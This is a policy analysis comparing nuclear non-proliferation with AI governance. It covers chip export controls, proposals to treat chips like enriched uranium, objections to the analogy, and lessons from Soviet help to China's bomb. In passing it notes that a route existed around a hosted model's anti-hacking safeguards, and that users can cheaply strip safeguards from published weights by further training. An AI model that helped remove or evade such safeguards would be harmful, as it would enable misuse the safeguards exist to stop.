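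China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents are a little over a tenth of the 20 million that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025, so the ratio in the example is close to the actual ratio of the two countries' compute. Yet open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were only about four months behind in May 2026, a shorter lag than any in the table. By the simple formula, a lag of four months would require about 70% of the leader's compute if a is 3, and about 40% even if a is 16. National totals are a crude guide, because a developer can concentrate its chips on one large training run. But unless Chinese developers have far more compute than estimated, either they are catching up by other means, such as distillation, using published methods or inventing better ones, or the benchmarks understate their lag.

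## Arguments from nuclear weapons to AI

Robichaud suggested in 2023 that compute probably limits AI the way fissile material limits nuclear weapons. Chinese developers have since stayed only months behind American companies with far fewer chips, which is evidence against his view. But the United States already restricts chips much as supplier countries restrict nuclear goods, and many researchers find the comparison useful.

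### How researchers use nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for writing in English, then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

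| Problem area | Nuclear history used | One lesson that Hatz reports |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Fission research, the Manhattan Project, failed post-war plans for international control | Secrets leak, so a leading project should not count on a long head start |
| International security and strategy | The arms race, deterrence, export controls | Safety work can raise the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner |
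| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties | Inspectors could probably verify an AI agreement if it dealt with chips |
| Domestic safety regulation | Rules and liability law for nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Hatz mostly defends the comparison against critics who say the two technologies are too different. She argues that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require close similarity. It gives them a vocabulary for strategic competition, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for ambitious proposals. Her cautions about method are that nuclear history happened only once, that nobody can know how it would have gone otherwise, and that AI may change faster than researchers can find the right comparison.

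Her selection rules exclude critics who reject the comparison without studying a nuclear case, so they probably make it look more useful than researchers in general think it is. Her defence also helps less when someone wants to copy a particular policy, because counting and restricting a scarce input will work for AI only if AI has an input that is similar in the relevant ways.

None of the studies she describes is about one country helping another to build a bomb. The closest is Jeffrey Ding's work on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing secrets. The Soviet advisers who told their Chinese colleagues as little as possible were also worried about exposing secrets.

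### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark scores. They also point out that leading AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count and restrict them, which they can't do with ideas.

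Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Sastry and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, by contrast, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose licences that record every sale and resale, with inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips stay where they should be. Unlike uranium, chips could also have safeguards built in. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and its maker could design it to stop working unless it regularly receives a new authorisation. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks, according to Chatham House's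 *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The same paper questions whether chip controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that accept tracking and safeguards could buy large numbers of advanced chips. This resembles the NPT's offer of civilian technology in return for restraint.

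The 95% correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Compute varies so much between AI models that the overall correlation could be high even if one model took ten times as much compute as another that performs equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues are also optimistic when they say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, since American analysts could see Lanzhou from the air and still misjudged what it was making. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips are harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

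The proposal is also narrower than its slogan implies, since it aims to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, while superpowers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors think American companies could not realistically protect their model weights from a superpower's spies, and that trying would drive out foreign researchers. At most of these companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. Soviet help to China therefore tests whether a large and determined state can be kept from catching up, which the proposal does not promise.

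Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because both are machines used to make the product. Enriched uranium would then correspond to the finished model. This comparison is more accurate but less encouraging for supporters of chip controls, because if Kemp is right about centrifuges, export controls on them are not what has kept the number of nuclear states low.

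### Objections and replies

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Strict controls on AI therefore affect many more people than strict controls on nuclear technology.

An American order of June 2026 illustrates the problem. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company believed the government was worried about a way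 to get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

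Controls on chips need not be so disruptive. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting them to specialised AI chips, which would spare ordinary computers and phones. AI's wide usefulness makes it more expensive to control, but not impossible.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalent ones, and better methods reduce how many chips a developer needs. They are right, but they exaggerate the contrast when they say nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. China found its own uranium but lacked a plant to enrich it, and other countries can learn to build enrichment plants, just as they can learn to build chip factories.

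Controls can slow a country down even when they are partly evaded. Asia Society reports that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields about a third of TSMC's. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls buy time, and Sastry and colleagues say such controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it. They disagree mainly about whether the delay justifies the controls' downsides.

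*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) accepts that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, but argues that AI lacks nuclear technology's clear line between civilian and military use. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is less clear than they suggest. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan reprocesses fuel for civilian use, and enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Still, inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4% or 90%, and they have no comparable measurement for an AI model, so the objection still holds, though less strongly.

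Klyman and Piliero's point about copying is harder to answer. They think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping an openly released model from spreading is nearly impossible. The other side largely agrees. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, since bomb designs have often been of little use to people who lacked the material and skills to build a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues call released weights "irreversibly proliferated" and propose an international ban on publishing models that match expert virologists. Such a ban might prevent a release but could not undo an earlier one.

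Finally, Horowitz and Kahn say a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. An old model may be of little use against a better one, while an old bomb still deters an enemy. This weakens the case for total denial and strengthens the case for delay, because even a temporary lead is worth something. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the case for strict chip controls depends on how close superintelligence is. Its claim in February that progress had plateaued looks doubtful after the models released since then, but how close superintelligence is remains the right question.

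### Comparing the inputs

How well the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI works for an input depends on whether a government can count it, whether someone can copy it, whether the supplier can take it back, and whether a clever developer can do without it.

| Input | Can it be counted? | Can it be copied? | Can it be taken back? | Can cleverness replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Yes, with some measurement error | No | Yes, if someone can find it | No |
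| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes, once found | Only by building another | No, except by dismantling or bombing | Partly, with a better process |
| Weapon designs | No | Yes, easily | No | Yes, as the Nth Country physicists showed |
| Trained nuclear staff | Yes, but not what they know | Slowly, by training others | They can go home, but their students stay | Partly, by trial and error |
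| AI chips | Yes, if sellers and owners report honestly | Only in an advanced factory | Rarely, unless they have remote locks | Increasingly, with better training methods |
| Chip factories | Yes | Only by building another | No, but suppliers can stop servicing them | Partly, at higher cost |
| Model weights | No, once they are public | Yes, almost free | No, once they are public | Yes, by training another model |
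| AI researchers | Yes, but not what they know | Slowly, by training others | They can leave, but their colleagues keep what they learned | Partly, with published methods |

Chips are most like fissile material on the first two tests. Trained people seem to play much the same role in both fields. Model weights fit the comparison worst, because they can be copied as easily as a weapon design but already contain the result of the expensive training.

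The last column shows the most important difference between chips and fissile material. Physics fixes the separative work needed to produce a given quantity of HEU at a given level of waste, whether the plant uses diffusion or centrifuges. Engineers have made each unit of that work much cheaper, but they cannot reduce the number of units required.

AI developers can reduce the amount of compute a given capability requires, as well as the price of that compute. If the amount falls by a factor of three a year, which is among the lower estimates, then after three years 750 H100s could do what took about 20,000 at the start. The American limit on renting compute to Chinese companies is roughly 750 H100s, so if it never changed, it would allow more capable models every year. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to license more and more ordinary users.

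Better methods help the leaders as well as those behind them, so chip controls are better suited to preserving a lead than to keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach for good. Nuclear controls can keep a bomb out of reach for good, because a state without enough fissile material cannot build one, however good its engineers are.

### Five lessons from the Chinese case

The table shows how far five lessons from Soviet help to China apply to the main ways of passing on AI capability. A hosted model is one that customers use over the internet while the developer keeps the weights.

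| Lesson | Chip sales | Rented compute | Hosted model | Published weights | Movement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers cannot recall training and plants | Yes, but chips age | No, except for models already trained | No, except for answers already collected | Yes | Yes |
| A late refusal costs the supplier its leverage | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, from the moment of release | Yes |
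| Civilian help can serve military ends | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the developer can refuse requests | Yes | Yes |
| Suppliers act for political reasons that change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for future releases | Yes |
| Withholding a design matters less when another input sets the pace | No, if chips set the pace | No, if chips set the pace | Often, if the user lacks something else | No, because weights replace the training | Yes for AI methods, no for chipmaking |

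A customer keeps the chips it has bought, as China kept the Soviet machines, although chips lose their value sooner than an enrichment plant does. With rented compute and hosted models, the supplier keeps the machines and can cut off a customer within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The customer still keeps any model it has trained on the rented chips and any answers it has collected for distillation. Nobody can take back published weights or what an engineer has taught colleagues.

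The Soviet Union had little left to threaten China with after 1960, and the United States may have lost some of its influence in the same way. The United States approved sales of the H200 chip after years of restrictions, but in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. The Chinese government also told companies to stop ordering them. But prices on the unofficial market show that Chinese companies still want American chips, and they will want newer ones every few years, so the United States has probably kept more leverage than the Soviet Union did.

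A supplier may also refuse in order to delay the recipient rather than to gain leverage. Asia Society argues that controls are working if they force Chinese developers to use worse chips or rent chips abroad. Selling chips does not guarantee much influence either. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* notes that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

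A company that rents out compute or hosts a model has leverage only while its customers have no good alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the June shut-off led foreign customers to look for one. They describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of an open model the next day as a response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the shut-off could have influenced how it was marketed but can hardly have influenced the model itself. SMIC's progress after American staff left in 2022 suggests that the loss of leverage is clearer when the outside help comes from staff.

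Soviet civilian help trained people who later worked on China's bomb, but China still needed an enrichment plant, which Moscow could have withheld. AI has no such separate military step, because an army can use the same chips, weights and engineers as a company. The developer of a hosted model can see requests and refuse some of them. A company that rents out compute knows less about what its customers do, and Sastry and colleagues think that monitoring their computations across borders would be unacceptably intrusive with current techniques. When the weights are public, users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

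Like Khrushchev's policy towards China, American policy on chips has changed for reasons other than the danger of the technology. CSIS writes that officials have used export controls to raise revenue, promote industry and gain leverage in trade talks. Rules on rented compute and hosted models can change just as fast. A company cannot withdraw weights it has already published, though it can decide not to publish the next version. The same politics affect staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. The June order barred Anthropic's non-citizens from models they may have helped to build.

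China managed without the teaching model while it waited for uranium. The closest equivalent of that model in AI is a training method. Learning a better method does little for a developer that still has too few chips for the training run, so a researcher who changes employer may matter less than a shipment of chips. The opposite may be true in chipmaking, where know-how is itself scarce.

Weights differ from a weapon design because whoever has them can skip the training, but they are not enough on their own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that, under most plausible rules, someone using AI to automate forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. A government could therefore prevent this by reliably controlling either one. If a capable model is already public, the government can control only the chips, and would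 have to monitor even the smaller numbers of chips needed to run it rather than train it. Refusing someone access to a hosted model also makes little difference if they lack the data or engineers to use it, or can download a model that is almost as good.
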